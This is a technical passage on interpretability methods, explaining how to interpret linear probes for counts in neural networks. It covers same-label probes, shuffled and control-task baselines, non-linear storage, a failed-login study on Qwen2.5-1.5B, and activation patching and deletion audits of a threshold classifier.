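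The score also depends on the test inputs. The same activation gives an R² of 0.66 if 15 tosses of a fair coin decide which items are marked, and 0.94 if the test leaves out the counts from 5 to 10.

A same-label probe removes this effect. The researcher fits and tests one probe using only inputs whose correct answer is yes, and another using only those whose correct answer is no. Within each group the decision bit never changes, so it can't help predict the count. The table compares the two methods for several activations. In two rows the activation is the count plus normally distributed noise, as in the earlier example of approximate magnitudes.

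| What the activation holds | R², all inputs | R², no-inputs only | R², yes-inputs only | Exact after rounding (all inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision bit | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| One ReLU neuron (0 for counts up to 7, then 1 to 8) | 0.83 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Count capped at 8 | 0.83 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Count plus noise, standard deviation 2 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 23% |
| Count plus noise, standard deviation 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 74% |
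| Exact count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The ReLU neuron, the capped count and the noisier count get almost the same score when the probe uses all inputs. Their same-label scores differ because the ReLU neuron distinguishes between counts among the yes inputs, the capped count does so among the no inputs, and the noisier count does both imperfectly.

If the classifier makes mistakes, its answer alone can still produce a same-label score slightly above zero. The noisy classifier described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1, gives most of its wrong answers at counts of 7 and 8. Among inputs whose correct answer is yes, a wrong no therefore makes a count of 8 or 9 more likely, so the classifier's answer alone predicts the count with an R² of about 0.10. Restricting the probe to inputs that share both the correct label and the classifier's answer removes this effect.

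Another method keeps all the inputs but shuffles the counts among those that share an answer. A probe fitted to the shuffled counts can learn only what the answer reveals about the count, so if the real probe does better, it must be using further information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Copying works more often from early positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

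### From R² to exact counts

In the table, a probe with an R² of 0.99 gets the exact count only 74% of the time. R² measures the size of the errors relative to the spread of the counts, so the same R² allows larger errors when the counts are more spread out.

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) asked language models questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. A linear probe on Qwen3-8B predicted counts from 1 to 9 with an R² of 0.993, and rounding its predictions gave the exact count for 96.0% of test prompts. If the errors were normally distributed, rounding at the same R² would give the exact count about 82% of the time for counts from 0 to 15, and only 16% of the time for counts from 0 to 100.

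A narrow range of counts can also lower a probe's R² without making the probe less accurate. In another of Garcia's tests, the counts were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, and the first-layer probe had an R² of 0.977 on all prompts but only 0.664 on easy ones. An appendix indicates that the easy prompts were those with counts of 1 to 3. If so, the typical error was about 0.6 on all prompts and 0.5 on the easy ones, and R² fell because the easy prompts' counts hardly vary.

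An average error can mislead in the same way. Khoshnoodi and Bargal reported an average error of 2.49 for clips with 1 to 20 repetitions. A probe could achieve almost the same average error, 2.5, from a single bit showing whether the count was at least 11, by answering 15 if it was and 5 if it wasn't. The video model's activation carries more information than this, because the probe was exactly right on about 25% of clips and within one repetition on 50%, while the one-bit strategy would achieve 10% and 30%.

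A single score for all counts can also hide large differences in how well a probe recovers each one. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra used a linear readout to recover the count from two language models with about 30 billion parameters each, even when a model answered wrongly. But the average activations for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. If, for example, neighbouring low counts were 1 unit apart along the probe's direction, neighbouring high counts were 0.25 units apart, and the error had a standard deviation of 0.2 throughout, choosing the nearest count would be right about 99% of the time for low counts and 47% for high ones. For a threshold classifier, measuring the probe's exact accuracy at each count would show whether its errors fall mainly above the threshold, as with a capped count, or on both sides of it.

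### Linear probes that disagree

Whether a count seems to be present can depend on the choice of linear probe. Suppose an activation is a single number, the exact count c. A yes-or-no probe for "exactly 7" compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, so it can't accept 7 while rejecting both 6 and 8, for the reason given earlier for "exactly 8". The most accurate such probe always answers no, which is right for 15 of the 16 counts (94%) but never detects a 7.

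A probe with one sum for each candidate count j can use the scores introduced earlier:

jc − j²/2 = c²/2 − (c − j)²/2.

The term c²/2 is the same for every candidate, so the candidate nearest to c gets the largest score. This probe identifies every 7, although it also computes only weighted sums.

If a single sum recovers the count from an activation accurately enough for rounding to give the right answer, a multi-class probe can apply the same scores to that sum and do equally well. So when a single sum succeeds and a multi-class probe fails on the same activations, the problem must lie in how the researcher fitted the multi-class probe. This seems to have happened in Garcia's experiments. At the second layer of Qwen3-8B, the single sum gave 96.0% exact counts, but a multi-class classifier gave only 47.8%. If both probes used the same activations, the classifier, which had nine times as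 many weights to fit, may have needed more examples or different settings.

When only the single sum fails, the disagreement can say something about the activations themselves. El-Shangiti and colleagues, who reported a case of this, fitted four types of probe to the same activations from four vision-language models. If x is the activation, the probes predict

- single sum: w · x + b, rounded to the nearest whole number
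- multi-class: the count i with the largest wᵢ · x
- circular: the angle of the point (w₁ · x, w₂ · x), multiplied by 10/2π
- small neural network: the count with the largest output after a layer of 512 ReLU neurons

The last three probes had F1 scores above 80%, and on the largest model they were nearly perfect. The count was therefore decodable, but in many layers it was not evenly spaced along a single direction. The researchers also argue that the recovered counts reflect real structure in the activations, because the neural network did little better than the simpler probes. If the probes had been computing the counts themselves, the neural network, which is more flexible, should have had a larger advantage.

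### Counts that come from the input or its correlates

A probe can recover a count that the network never computed, because the probe itself can add up the raw marks. Sometimes researchers instead add up the probe's outputs. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of a Go board, using training pictures with at most 49 stones each. They then fitted a yes-or-no probe that detects whether one patch of the picture contains a black stone. Their "hidden number" is the sum of this probe's outputs over all 361 patches.

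The researchers added up the probe's outputs for each patch, and the total matched the true count on boards with up to 120 stones, while the model's own answers were never right above 49. Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that the image-processing part of the model represents quantity far beyond its training range. But because the researchers did the adding, the match shows only that each patch's activation indicates whether a stone is there. The same method could recover a count from the picture itself. The match is good evidence for their narrower claim that the model retains information about individual stones on crowded boards. They also fitted separate probes inside the language-processing part, which test more directly for a representation of magnitude.

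A probe may also recover the count from something that varies with it. El-Shangiti and colleagues used objects of a fixed size on a white background, so the coloured area increased with the number of objects. When all the objects have the same shape, the area determines the count exactly, so a probe that recovers one will recover the other. The researchers raise a similar concern about probes that detect the model's errors from its image-processing activations. The model errs more often on crowded pictures, so those probes may detect crowding instead of errors.

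In text, the obvious correlate of count is length. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports an R² above 0.99 for count probes from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B onwards, compared with −0.17 for the input embeddings. The network had therefore brought information about the count to the probed position. But in a prompt that repeats one token n times in a fixed frame, n also determines the prompt's length, so information about position would be enough. Garcia avoided this problem in his main set of prompts by combining every count with the same four passage lengths.

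Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested several correlates of their video counts. Clips with more repetitions tend to last longer, with a correlation of 0.62 over the full set, so they compared the probe with a predictor that used only duration. The duration predictor was off by an average of 57% of the true count, and the probe by 30%. After they adjusted for duration, the probe's predictions still had a correlation of 0.71 with the true count. They also tried to predict whether a clip came from the start, middle or end of its source video. A probe was right for only 38.7% of clips, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so position was unlikely to explain the counts.

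As a further test, the researchers generated 10,000 simple four-second animations in which a single feature, such as the size of a disc, went through 1 to 20 complete cycles. The probe on Cosmos-Reason2-8B came within one cycle of the true count for 91.4% of these clips, compared with 16.1% for the model's own answers. The researchers conclude that the decodable count reflects the repetitions and not duration, position or scenery.

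Because the duration is fixed, the probe can't be inferring the count from it, but it could be detecting speed, since 20 cycles in four seconds always means five per second. The models also received only about 16 frames of each animation, too few to show 20 cycles separately, so at the highest counts the probe must rely on some other pattern in the frames. Testing animations that vary in both speed and duration, with enough frames to show every cycle, would distinguish a count from these alternatives.

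### Baselines for probes

Researchers use several baselines to find out how much of a probe's score to attribute to the network, such as fitting the same probe to an untrained network with random weights. As Hermann and Lampinen found with letters in images, random weights can leave a lot of information decodable. This is a particular problem for counts in transformers, because attention weights are often nearly equal before training, and averaging a fixed number of items preserves the count. If a probe does as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, its success isn't evidence of what the network learned.

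A shuffled-label baseline tests the probing procedure. The researcher pairs each activation with the count of a random other input, fits the probe to these pairs and tests it against the true counts. If the score is high, something is wrong with the split between fitting and testing. Garcia's shuffled probes had an average R² of −0.042, compared with 0.990 for the real counts. But an activation that encoded only the decision bit would also pass this test, scoring 0.75 with the real counts and about 0 with shuffled ones. Shuffling disconnects the activations from everything that varies with the count, so it can't show which of these quantities the probe recovered.

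*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) scores a probe as 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error with shuffled targets. Khoshnoodi and Bargal's probe scores 1 − 2.49/6.57 = 0.62, meaning its error is 62% lower. Compared with simply answering 10 every time, its error is only 50% lower.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a flexible probe might learn a task by itself, so they also trained probes on a control task with random labels. For parts of speech, for example, each distinct word gets a fixed random tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear probes and small neural networks had similar accuracy on parts of speech, but the linear probes were more selective.

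A control task can mislead if the activations contain what the probe needs to solve it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on the control task's random tags, only about 20 percentage points below its score on the real tags. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although tests on a network with random weights suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the activations identify the words, which is all the control task requires.

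A control task could replace each count with a random number, such as 11 for every 3 and 2 for every 4. If an activation encodes the exact count, a multi-class probe would learn these substitutes perfectly, so its selectivity would be zero. A probe that computes a single weighted sum would fail, because it depends on the order of the counts and the substitutes scramble it. This control tests whether a probe relies on that order, so zero selectivity is no reason to doubt that the activation encodes the count.

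Even a probe that beats all these baselines doesn't show that the task required the count. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on versions of a task that required a linguistic property, such as verb tense, and on versions that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

A recent experiment with counts shows how these checks work together. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to keep three running totals while reading a sequence that uses four symbols: *a*, *b* and an opposite for each. The first total, X, rises by 1 with each *a* and falls by 1 with each opposite of *a*. Y does the same for *b*. Each *b* also adds the current value of X to the third total, Z, and each opposite of *b* subtracts it. The task so defined requires the number of *a*s minus the number of their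 opposites, but not the two numbers separately.

Zhang and Li fitted probes to first-layer activations from one model on 2,048 sequences and tested them on another 2,048. The probes recovered both counts separately. The table compares the probe for the number of *a*s with three controls at the 64th symbol, where that symbol was *b*.

| Readout for the number of *a*s | R² | Exact after rounding |
|---|---|---|
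| First-layer activation | Not given in their table of results | 100% |
| Embedding of the current symbol | −0.0005 | 9.6% |
| Activation, with shuffled counts in fitting | −0.014 | 10.2% |
| True values of X and Y, and the current symbol | 0.67 | 19.6% |

The embedding control shows that the count at this position came from earlier symbols, and the shuffled control shows that the fitting procedure was sound. The last control is the most informative because it tests how well the totals that the task requires predict the number of *a*s. If all four symbols are equally likely, X alone explains two thirds of the variance in that number, which matches the 0.67. This control serves the same purpose as the decision bit in the 15-item example, and the exact scores show that the activation carries much more information about the number of *a*s than the totals do.

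None of these controls is an untrained network, so some of this surplus may come from the averaging that attention does even without training. Zhang and Li note that the result doesn't rule out nonlinear encodings of the totals or prove that the model's output uses the recovered counts.

They fitted these probes separately at each position, where the count and the average per symbol are interchangeable. In a follow-up, they fitted a single probe for X to nine positions at once, and in the second layer its R² was at least 0.99 from the 16th symbol onwards. A single probe for X divided by the number of symbols also did well. So the results don't show whether the network stores a total, an average or both.

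### Accurate probes beside wrong answers

The recent studies also show that a probe's accuracy can differ greatly from the network's. When Garcia restricted Qwen3-8B's answers to the digits 1 to 9, the model gave the right count on 13.7% of prompts, little better than the 11.1% expected from guessing. On more natural prompts, it was right 88.7% of the time. The best probes had an R² above 0.99 in both cases, so their scores did not predict whether the model would answer correctly.

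In *Repeated-Token Counting*, probes on the middle and later layers of Llama-3.2-1B scored better on lists of one repeated token, where the model answered wrongly, than on lists of different tokens, where it answered correctly. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) mentions other cases where the count was recoverable even though the model answered wrongly, including one in which models count characters.

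Many of these studies conclude that the model has the count but fails to report it. Garcia writes that the model "knows the count". The probes support the claim that the model has the count, in the sense that the count can be decoded, but each probe needed hundreds of labelled examples to find the right weights, and the model's output stage may never have learned such weights. El-Shangiti and colleagues found that probes for the true count scored best in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer. This fits with the answer forming separately and later, but comparing the layers where two probes score best can't establish that. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a running count could be decoded at every depth tested in six models, but that shifting the final position's activation along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer.

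Most of these experiments required the models to output a number, so a correct answer depended on the exact count. A classifier for "at least 8" can be correct without the exact count, and its training may not reward distinguishing 8 from 9. Successful probes on models that report counts are therefore weak evidence about whether a threshold classifier represents exact counts.

An experiment by Pang and colleagues comes closer to a threshold decision. They gave their model a picture and a list of characters and asked whether the two contained the same number. The model was right more than 70% of the time for pictures with 50 to 99 stones, although it could never name those numbers itself. The task tests for equality, and their description of it does not include how far apart the unequal numbers were, so a rough sense of magnitude might be enough for many of the pairs.

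Garcia asked Qwen3-8B which of two animals appeared more often in a passage. A probe at the second layer recovered the count of one animal with an R² of 0.9998, but the model chose the right animal only 51.4% of the time. A count can therefore be almost perfectly decodable even when the model's majority decisions are no better than chance. Garcia argues that the model must count internally to find the majority, but this isn't necessary in general, because a model can also use detectors for groups of items or compare proportions. A model that performs at chance also gives no evidence of how a successful one would decide. The test was small, with 136 prompts and a single random split.

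## What a failed count probe shows

A count probe fails when it predicts the count no better than the classifier's answer alone does. For "at least 8", that means an R² of at most about 0.75 on all inputs and about zero for the same-label probes. Su and Zhang list three possible reasons for a null result: the activation lacks the signal, the probe is too weak to recover it, or the sample is too small for it to show. A count probe can also fail because the network keeps a closely related quantity instead of the count.

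| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Fit the same probe on more inputs | The score keeps rising |
| Non-linear storage | Fit a small neural network to the same activations | It recovers the count |
| A related quantity | Fit linear probes for other candidates, such as the share of marked items | One of them succeeds |
| No count | All of the above | Nothing recovers the count |

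The last explanation is the hardest to establish, because there is always another kind of probe to try.

### Too few examples

A probe can fail even when one of the numbers in an activation is the exact count, suitably rescaled. Suppose the activation has 4,000 numbers that vary independently and by the same amount. Fewer than 4,000 examples don't determine which number is the count, because many sets of weights fit them perfectly. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. With n examples, this probe's R² on new inputs is about n/4,000, so the 1,280 examples used earlier would give 0.32 and twice as many would give 0.64. With more than 4,000 examples, the probe predicts the count perfectly.

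An R² of 0.32 is well below the 0.75 a probe would get from the decision bit alone. If the classifier answers correctly from this layer, the layer must encode at least that bit, so the low score suggests that the probe is faulty or that the layer stores the bit non-linearly.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and researchers often keep only the directions with the most variation before fitting a probe. Su and Zhang tested this step by adding an artificial signal to activations of 512 numbers. The signal's correlation with the target reached 0.79, but the probe never detected it because their procedure had discarded it when reducing each activation to two numbers. When they added the signal after the reduction, the probe detected it at least as often as they had predicted. More data would not have fixed the first failure. Researchers can test a count probe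 in the same way, by adding a small multiple of the true count to the activations and checking whether the whole procedure detects it.

The number of inputs can also overstate the amount of data. Su and Zhang had 176 video sequences from 22 flight programs, each shown in eight versions. For one of the quantities they studied, the 176 sequences were equivalent to only about 31 independent ones. They therefore estimated the smallest correlation their test could have detected before interpreting a null result. A count probe fitted on many rewordings of a few lists would also have fewer independent samples than inputs.

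### Non-linear storage

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* gives a clear example of information that a linear probe misses. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small classifier to detect eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food or contains a question. After a particular layer, the network represents seven of the features linearly and the eighth nonlinearly. Entrants had to identify the eighth feature and explain how the network represents it.

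For each feature, one entrant fitted two probes to the 64 numbers in this layer, one linear and the other a small neural network. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995, where 0.5 is chance. For "country", which marks texts that mention a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. The layer therefore contained information about whether a text mentions a country, but a weighted sum of the 64 numbers couldn't recover it.

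The entrant then tried to explain this, starting with the simplest hypotheses. The first was that "country" was a logical combination of two other features, such as "one or the other but not both". The entrant tested three kinds of combination for all 21 pairs of the other features, and the best of the 63 matched "country" only 51.2% of the time. A plot of the activations then showed that texts mentioning a country lay closer to the middle than the others did. Assigning each text to the nearer class average was right only 49.5% of the time, so the classes didn't form two separate clusters. The overall length of the activation separated the classes better, with an AUC of 0.79, which suggested that distance mattered in some directions but not in others.

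The entrant next fitted a curved boundary, using squares and products of the activation's eight main components, which raised the AUC to 0.973. One direction contributed more than three times as much to the boundary as any other, and it nearly coincided with the direction that the network uses for "food" (cosine similarity 0.87, where 1 means identical). The entrant therefore squared each text's position along the food direction. This single number predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

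The network thus stores two features along one line. Texts that mention food lie on the positive side and the rest lie on the negative side. Texts that mention a country lie near zero and the rest lie far from it on either side. A weighted sum can only rise or only fall along the line, so it can't separate the texts near zero from those on both sides. All four combinations of food and country were about equally common in the data, so a correlation between them doesn't explain this arrangement.

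A flexible probe might have computed "country" itself from other information about the text, but two further results make this unlikely. Another entrant, who described the shape as distance from the centre of a plane, moved activations towards or away from that centre. Moving them inwards changed the network's answer from "no country" to "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving them outwards had the opposite effect in 99.2%. A third entrant's linear probes were right 99% of the time one layer before the layer in question, 43% at that layer and 96% one layer after it. Each layer in this network receives only the output of the previous one, so anything decodable at the later layer must have passed through the layer where the linear probe failed. In a transformer, this argument works only if one examines every position, because attention could bring in the information from other positions.

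"Country" is a yes-or-no feature and not a count, but a network could store a count in the same way. Suppose a layer of the 15-item classifier holds a single number

a = s · c,

where c is the count and s is +1 or −1, depending on some unrelated feature of the input. If both signs are equally likely at every count, a and c have no correlation, so the best single weighted sum ignores a and has an R² of zero. Using one sum per count doesn't help much. With ideal weights, such a probe could be right on 17 of every 32 inputs, by reading all the positive values correctly and giving up on the negative ones. But the usual fitting method, logistic regression, treats the two signs alike and sets the weights on a to zero, which leaves a one-in-sixteen guess. Ignoring the sign of a recovers the count every time.

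The network itself could use this format with only two ReLU neurons in the next layer, one computing a − 7 and the other −a − 7, because one of them is above zero exactly when the count is at least 8. A linear probe for the yes-or-no answer would also fail on this layer, with an AUC of 0.5. Probing for the answer is therefore a useful control. If a linear probe can't recover even the answer from a layer that a correct classifier relies on, its failure to recover the count is no evidence that the count is absent. If it does recover the answer, the count could still be there in a non-linear form.

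Sometimes a different linear probe is enough, as it was when El-Shangiti and colleagues replaced a single sum with one sum per count. Kadlčík and colleagues concluded from their wave-shaped probe that earlier work had "strongly underestimated" how accurately language models represent numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends wave-shaped probes from the input embeddings to every layer of six models, and still treats their accuracy as a lower bound on the accuracy of the representation. A failed probe gives a lower bound close to zero, so the representation could still contain any amount of information about the count.

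### A probe for the wrong quantity

Gurnee and colleagues wrote that their first probes of Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaking achieved little because, in hindsight, they had trained the probes on quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. The model represents position and width on separate curves before combining them.

The researchers made progress by starting from features, which are components of the activations that a learning procedure extracts without labels. In the prompt with the 42-character line, two features were active on the last word. One responded to character counts from about 35 to 55 and the other to counts from about 45 to 65. The researchers then averaged each feature's activity at every character count and found ten features that rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. They concluded that the character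 count was a sensible quantity to probe for.

The 15-item example shows how much a poorly chosen target can matter. Suppose the limit k varies from 1 to 15 independently of the count c, and a layer holds only the difference k − c. This is enough to decide "at least k", since the answer is yes whenever the difference is zero or less. A linear probe for the difference has an R² of 1, but one for the count has an R² of

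21.25 / (21.25 + 18.67) ≈ 0.53,

where 21.25 is the variance of the count and 18.67 the variance of the limit. A researcher who tried only the count might conclude that the network had a vague idea of it, when in fact the network holds a different quantity exactly.

If every test input had a limit of 8, the difference would be 8 − c and the count probe would be perfect, even though the network would be the same in both tests. Finding out which quantity a network represents therefore requires varying the candidates independently and fitting a probe for each. For threshold decisions, the obvious candidates are the capped count, the number of marks still needed and the share of items marked. No list of candidates can be complete, so it helps to look for structure in the activations before choosing a target, as Gurnee and colleagues eventually did.

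### Failed logins in Qwen2.5-1.5B

In 2026 a researcher argued that a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, lacked a count altogether. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions on a website where anyone could read, but only logged-in users could write. Three failed login attempts locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the number of failures to zero. A session was always in one of six states:

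- logged out with zero failures
- logged out with one failure
- logged out with two failures
- logged in
- locked
- rule broken

The current state never appeared in the transcripts, and the third failed attempt produced the same error message as the first two. After each event, the researcher used a linear probe to predict the state from the model's activation. The researcher fitted the probe on some sessions and tested it on others.

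| Method | Right on all cases | Right on cases where the order of events matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common state | 20% | Not given |
| Predicting from the words in the transcript | 76.9% | 53% |
| Best possible prediction from event totals | Not given | 60.4% |
| Linear probe | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The model's activations therefore carried information about the order of events, except for the difference between "two failures" and "locked". The probe recognised "zero failures" and "logged in" about 96% of the time, but "two failures" only 70%. When the researcher limited the answers to "two failures" and "locked" on the order-dependent cases, the probe was right 50.8% of the time. No other layer gave a meaningfully better result, and stating the rules at the start of the transcript raised the figure only to 56%.

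The probe also predicted "locked" more often as uneventful "filler" turns went by. Immediately after a failed attempt, it identified "two failures" correctly 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four filler turns and 10% after five to eight. For accounts that were locked, its accuracy rose from 59% to as much as 96%. The researcher took this to mean that the model was becoming more certain of a lockout. But locked accounts may have had longer uneventful stretches in the data. A probe that could detect the time since the last attempt, but not the number of failures, would then learn to predict "locked" after a long gap.

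These figures also suggest that the two states were sometimes distinguishable. Right after an attempt, the probe chose "two failures" for 82% of accounts with two failures and at most 41% of locked accounts. The event totals may explain this difference, since the figures don't appear to be limited to cases where order matters.

To test whether the model stored a definite but wrong count, the researcher trained two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model had stored a count of three after two failures, both probes should have output three. The new probes agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong, often with 79–93% confidence. Two probes guessing at random between two states would agree half the time. The researcher concluded that the probes were guessing and that the count was "genuinely not stored".

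The result is evidence against a stable wrong belief that a linear probe could read, but it doesn't rule out non-linear storage. If the model stored the number of failures with a varying sign, as in the example above, linear probes could not learn to read it, and two of them would disagree just as they would if there were no count. The study did not report a non-linear probe for this pair of states.

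Too little data can also make two probes disagree. In the earlier example with 4,000 numbers, the predictions of two probes fitted on 640 inputs each would have a correlation of only about 0.16, even though the activation holds the exact count. This explanation is less likely for the login probe, which had enough data to recognise the other states, but the difference between two and three failures may be harder to learn.

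*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar discrepancy in a search for directions that represent sentiment. For one model reading Yoruba, the directions estimated from separate halves of the texts had a cosine similarity of 0.101, but a linear probe on the same layer classified sentiment correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Good agreement can also mislead, since in another model the directions from separate halves had a similarity of 0.943 but almost exactly matched the direction for sentence length.

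The login model may also have stored a related quantity. Consider these two sequences of events:

- fail, log in, log out, fail, fail
- log in, log out, fail, fail, fail

Both sequences contain three failures, one login and one logout, but the first ends with two failures since the reset and the second ends with a locked account. A model that kept the total number of failures and ignored the reset would store a 3 for both, so it would score about 50% on the cases where the probe scored 50.8%. A probe for the total would test this explanation.

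Some evidence suggests that a model of this size can represent a count. In *Repeated-Token Counting*, linear probes on an instruction-tuned version of the same model predicted the number of repeated words in a list with an R² between 0.964 and 0.990 in layers 22 to 26. However, that experiment used only 13 prompts, and the model's task was to count.

By contrast, the login model was neither trained nor tested on judging whether an account was locked. It most likely didn't keep the count of failures in a linear form while reading, and it may not have needed to keep the count at all. The study cannot show how a network that makes the lockout decision correctly would represent the failures.

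A recurrent network that made this decision correctly would have to represent the two states differently, so a probe that found no difference would have missed it. A transformer could instead attend back to the transcript when the next attempt occurs, so a probe at an earlier position might correctly find no difference.

### Correct classifiers with no count to find

For small networks, one can sometimes prove that a count is absent without using a probe. Fifteen items give only 32,768 possible inputs, so one can run them all and check whether any inputs with different counts produce the same activation. If they do, no readout can recover the exact count. The earlier network with three pair detectors meets this condition, so a count probe for its no-inputs must fail, no matter how flexible it is or how much data it has, even though the network classifies every input correctly.

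A classifier for "at least 8" that sees all the items at once can also discard the count and still classify perfectly, so a failed count probe is not a sign of a defect.

A count probe can also succeed on a faulty classifier. If an image classifier detects "at least 8" marks by measuring total ink, the probe succeeds perfectly as long as every mark is the same size, but the classifier will misclassify seven large marks or nine small ones.

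## Auditing a classifier: whether the count it carries is the count it uses

To find out whether a classifier uses the count it holds, an auditor has to change that count inside the network. Marking another item in the input isn't enough, because it also changes the decision bit and any total of ink or length that the classifier might use instead.

An intervention is a change made inside a network. In activation patching, a common kind of intervention, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another and let the later layers continue from there.

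### Edits that cross the limit

In the "at least 8" classifier, changing the stored count from 9 to 14 should leave the answer at yes whether or not later layers use the count. Changing it from 9 to 6 is more informative, because a classifier that uses the count should switch to no.

Of the 120 pairs of different counts, 64 have one count on each side of the limit. If the auditor picks pairs at random, even a classifier that relies entirely on the stored count will change its answer in only 53% of the tests. An auditor who expected nearly 100% might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the count only half the time.

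An edit that doesn't cross the limit can still be useful if the auditor records the classifier's score. The table shows three classifiers that all store the count and a separate decision bit but differ in what their later layers read.

| Edit to the stored count | Score is σ(stored count − 7.5) | Score is 0.99 if the stored count is at least 8, otherwise 0.01 | Score depends only on the decision bit |
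|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 14 | 0.82 to 0.998 | No change | No change |
| 9 to 6 | 0.82 to 0.18 | 0.99 to 0.01 | No change |
| 7 to 8 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.01 to 0.99 | No change |

The middle classifier uses the stored count, but changing 9 to 14 affects neither its answer nor its score. To find out whether the stored number distinguishes 9 from 14, the auditor can subtract 3 from it on every input. This in effect moves the limit from 8 to 11. Counts of 8, 9 and 10 become 5, 6 and 7, which give no, while counts from 11 to 15 still give yes. If the layer held a count capped at 8, the same subtraction would turn every stored 8 into a 5, and all the yes-answers would become no. If later layers ignored the stored number, nothing would change.

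These tests work only if the edit changes the count but not the decision bit. Copying a whole activation from a run with 6 marks into a run with 9 changes both, so the answer will switch even if later layers use only the bit.

### Why deleting the count also damages the decision

Many audits delete a quantity from the activation instead of changing it, and check whether the network still works. This can give the wrong result for threshold decisions because the count and the decision bit are strongly correlated. In the 15-item example, their correlation is 0.87, the square root of the 0.75 that a count probe can score from the bit alone.

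The simplest failure occurs when a layer holds only the decision bit. The direction that best predicts the count is then the bit's own direction. Deleting this "count direction" destroys the answer, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the layer held a count and the classifier was using it.

Deletion can also mislead when the count and the bit are stored separately. Suppose a layer holds the exact count c and a bit d, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and later layers answer yes if the bit is above 0.5. A thorough deletion removes everything that a linear probe could use to predict the count, wherever it is in the activation. The stored count becomes a constant, and the bit becomes

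d − 0.094 × (c − 7.5),

because 0.094 is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the bit from the count. For 15 marks the edited bit is 0.29, so the answer changes to no. For 0 marks it is 0.71, so the answer changes to yes. The classifier is now wrong for counts of 0, 1, 2, 13, 14 and 15, although it never used the count. Its mistakes fall on what should be the easiest inputs, which is a sign that the deletion caused them.

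The auditor can avoid this by finding the count direction from inputs that share the same correct answer, as the same-label probe does. The bit is the same for all yes-inputs, so it doesn't affect the direction. Setting the stored count to a constant along this direction leaves the bit intact, so a classifier that uses the bit stays right on every input, while one that uses the count gives every input the same answer and is right on half of them. The auditor should also delete random directions, removing about as much of the activation each time, to check that the loss of accuracy is specific to the count.

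### Patching a network that counts

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared patching with probing in a vision transformer they had trained to count between 1 and 10 black shapes in a picture. A vision transformer divides a picture into squares and gives each square its own position. This one also has an extra position, called CLS, from which it produces the answer. It was right on every test picture.

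In one test, the researchers used two pictures, one with a single shape and the other with the same shape plus a second. They copied the activation at the shared shape's position from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. If that position held information only about its own shape, the answer should have stayed at 1, but patching the middle layers changed it to 2. Patching in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The position therefore held information about the whole picture, even though linear probes recovered the count poorly from shape positions in these layers.

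In the last layers the results were reversed. Probes on the shape positions were more than 90% accurate, but patching those positions had no effect. This is partly because the answer comes from the CLS position, so nothing at the other positions can affect the output after the last attention step. Probes on the CLS position also passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later attention steps wrote new information into CLS and overrode the earlier patches.

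Each probe received only one shape position per picture, and the count may have been spread over several, so the weak results in the middle layers don't show that the count was hard to read from the network as a whole. Patching one position from a four-shape picture into a one-shape picture raised the answer from 1 to 2, and patching two raised it to 3, but no combination tested raised it to 4. The probes were also trained on only 750 pictures, with activations of 768 numbers. The small sample can't be the whole explanation for the weak results, since the same amount of data was enough in the last layers.

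The researchers tested 20 pairs of pictures on one network that reported the count. If a classifier instead reported only whether a picture had at least eight marks, a patch that adds one to the count would change the answer only for pictures with exactly seven. An auditor who tested the same patch on pictures with three marks would see no effect unless the classifier's score changed.

### Moving a whole state or only the count

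Researchers can also patch the whole activation at a position and then test its parts separately. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* describes this for six models asked to report the number of items in a list. Shifting the activation at the final position along the probe's count direction almost never changed the answer. When the researchers replaced the whole last-layer activation with one from a list of a different length, the first token of the answer followed the replacement in 20 of 20 trials for every model.

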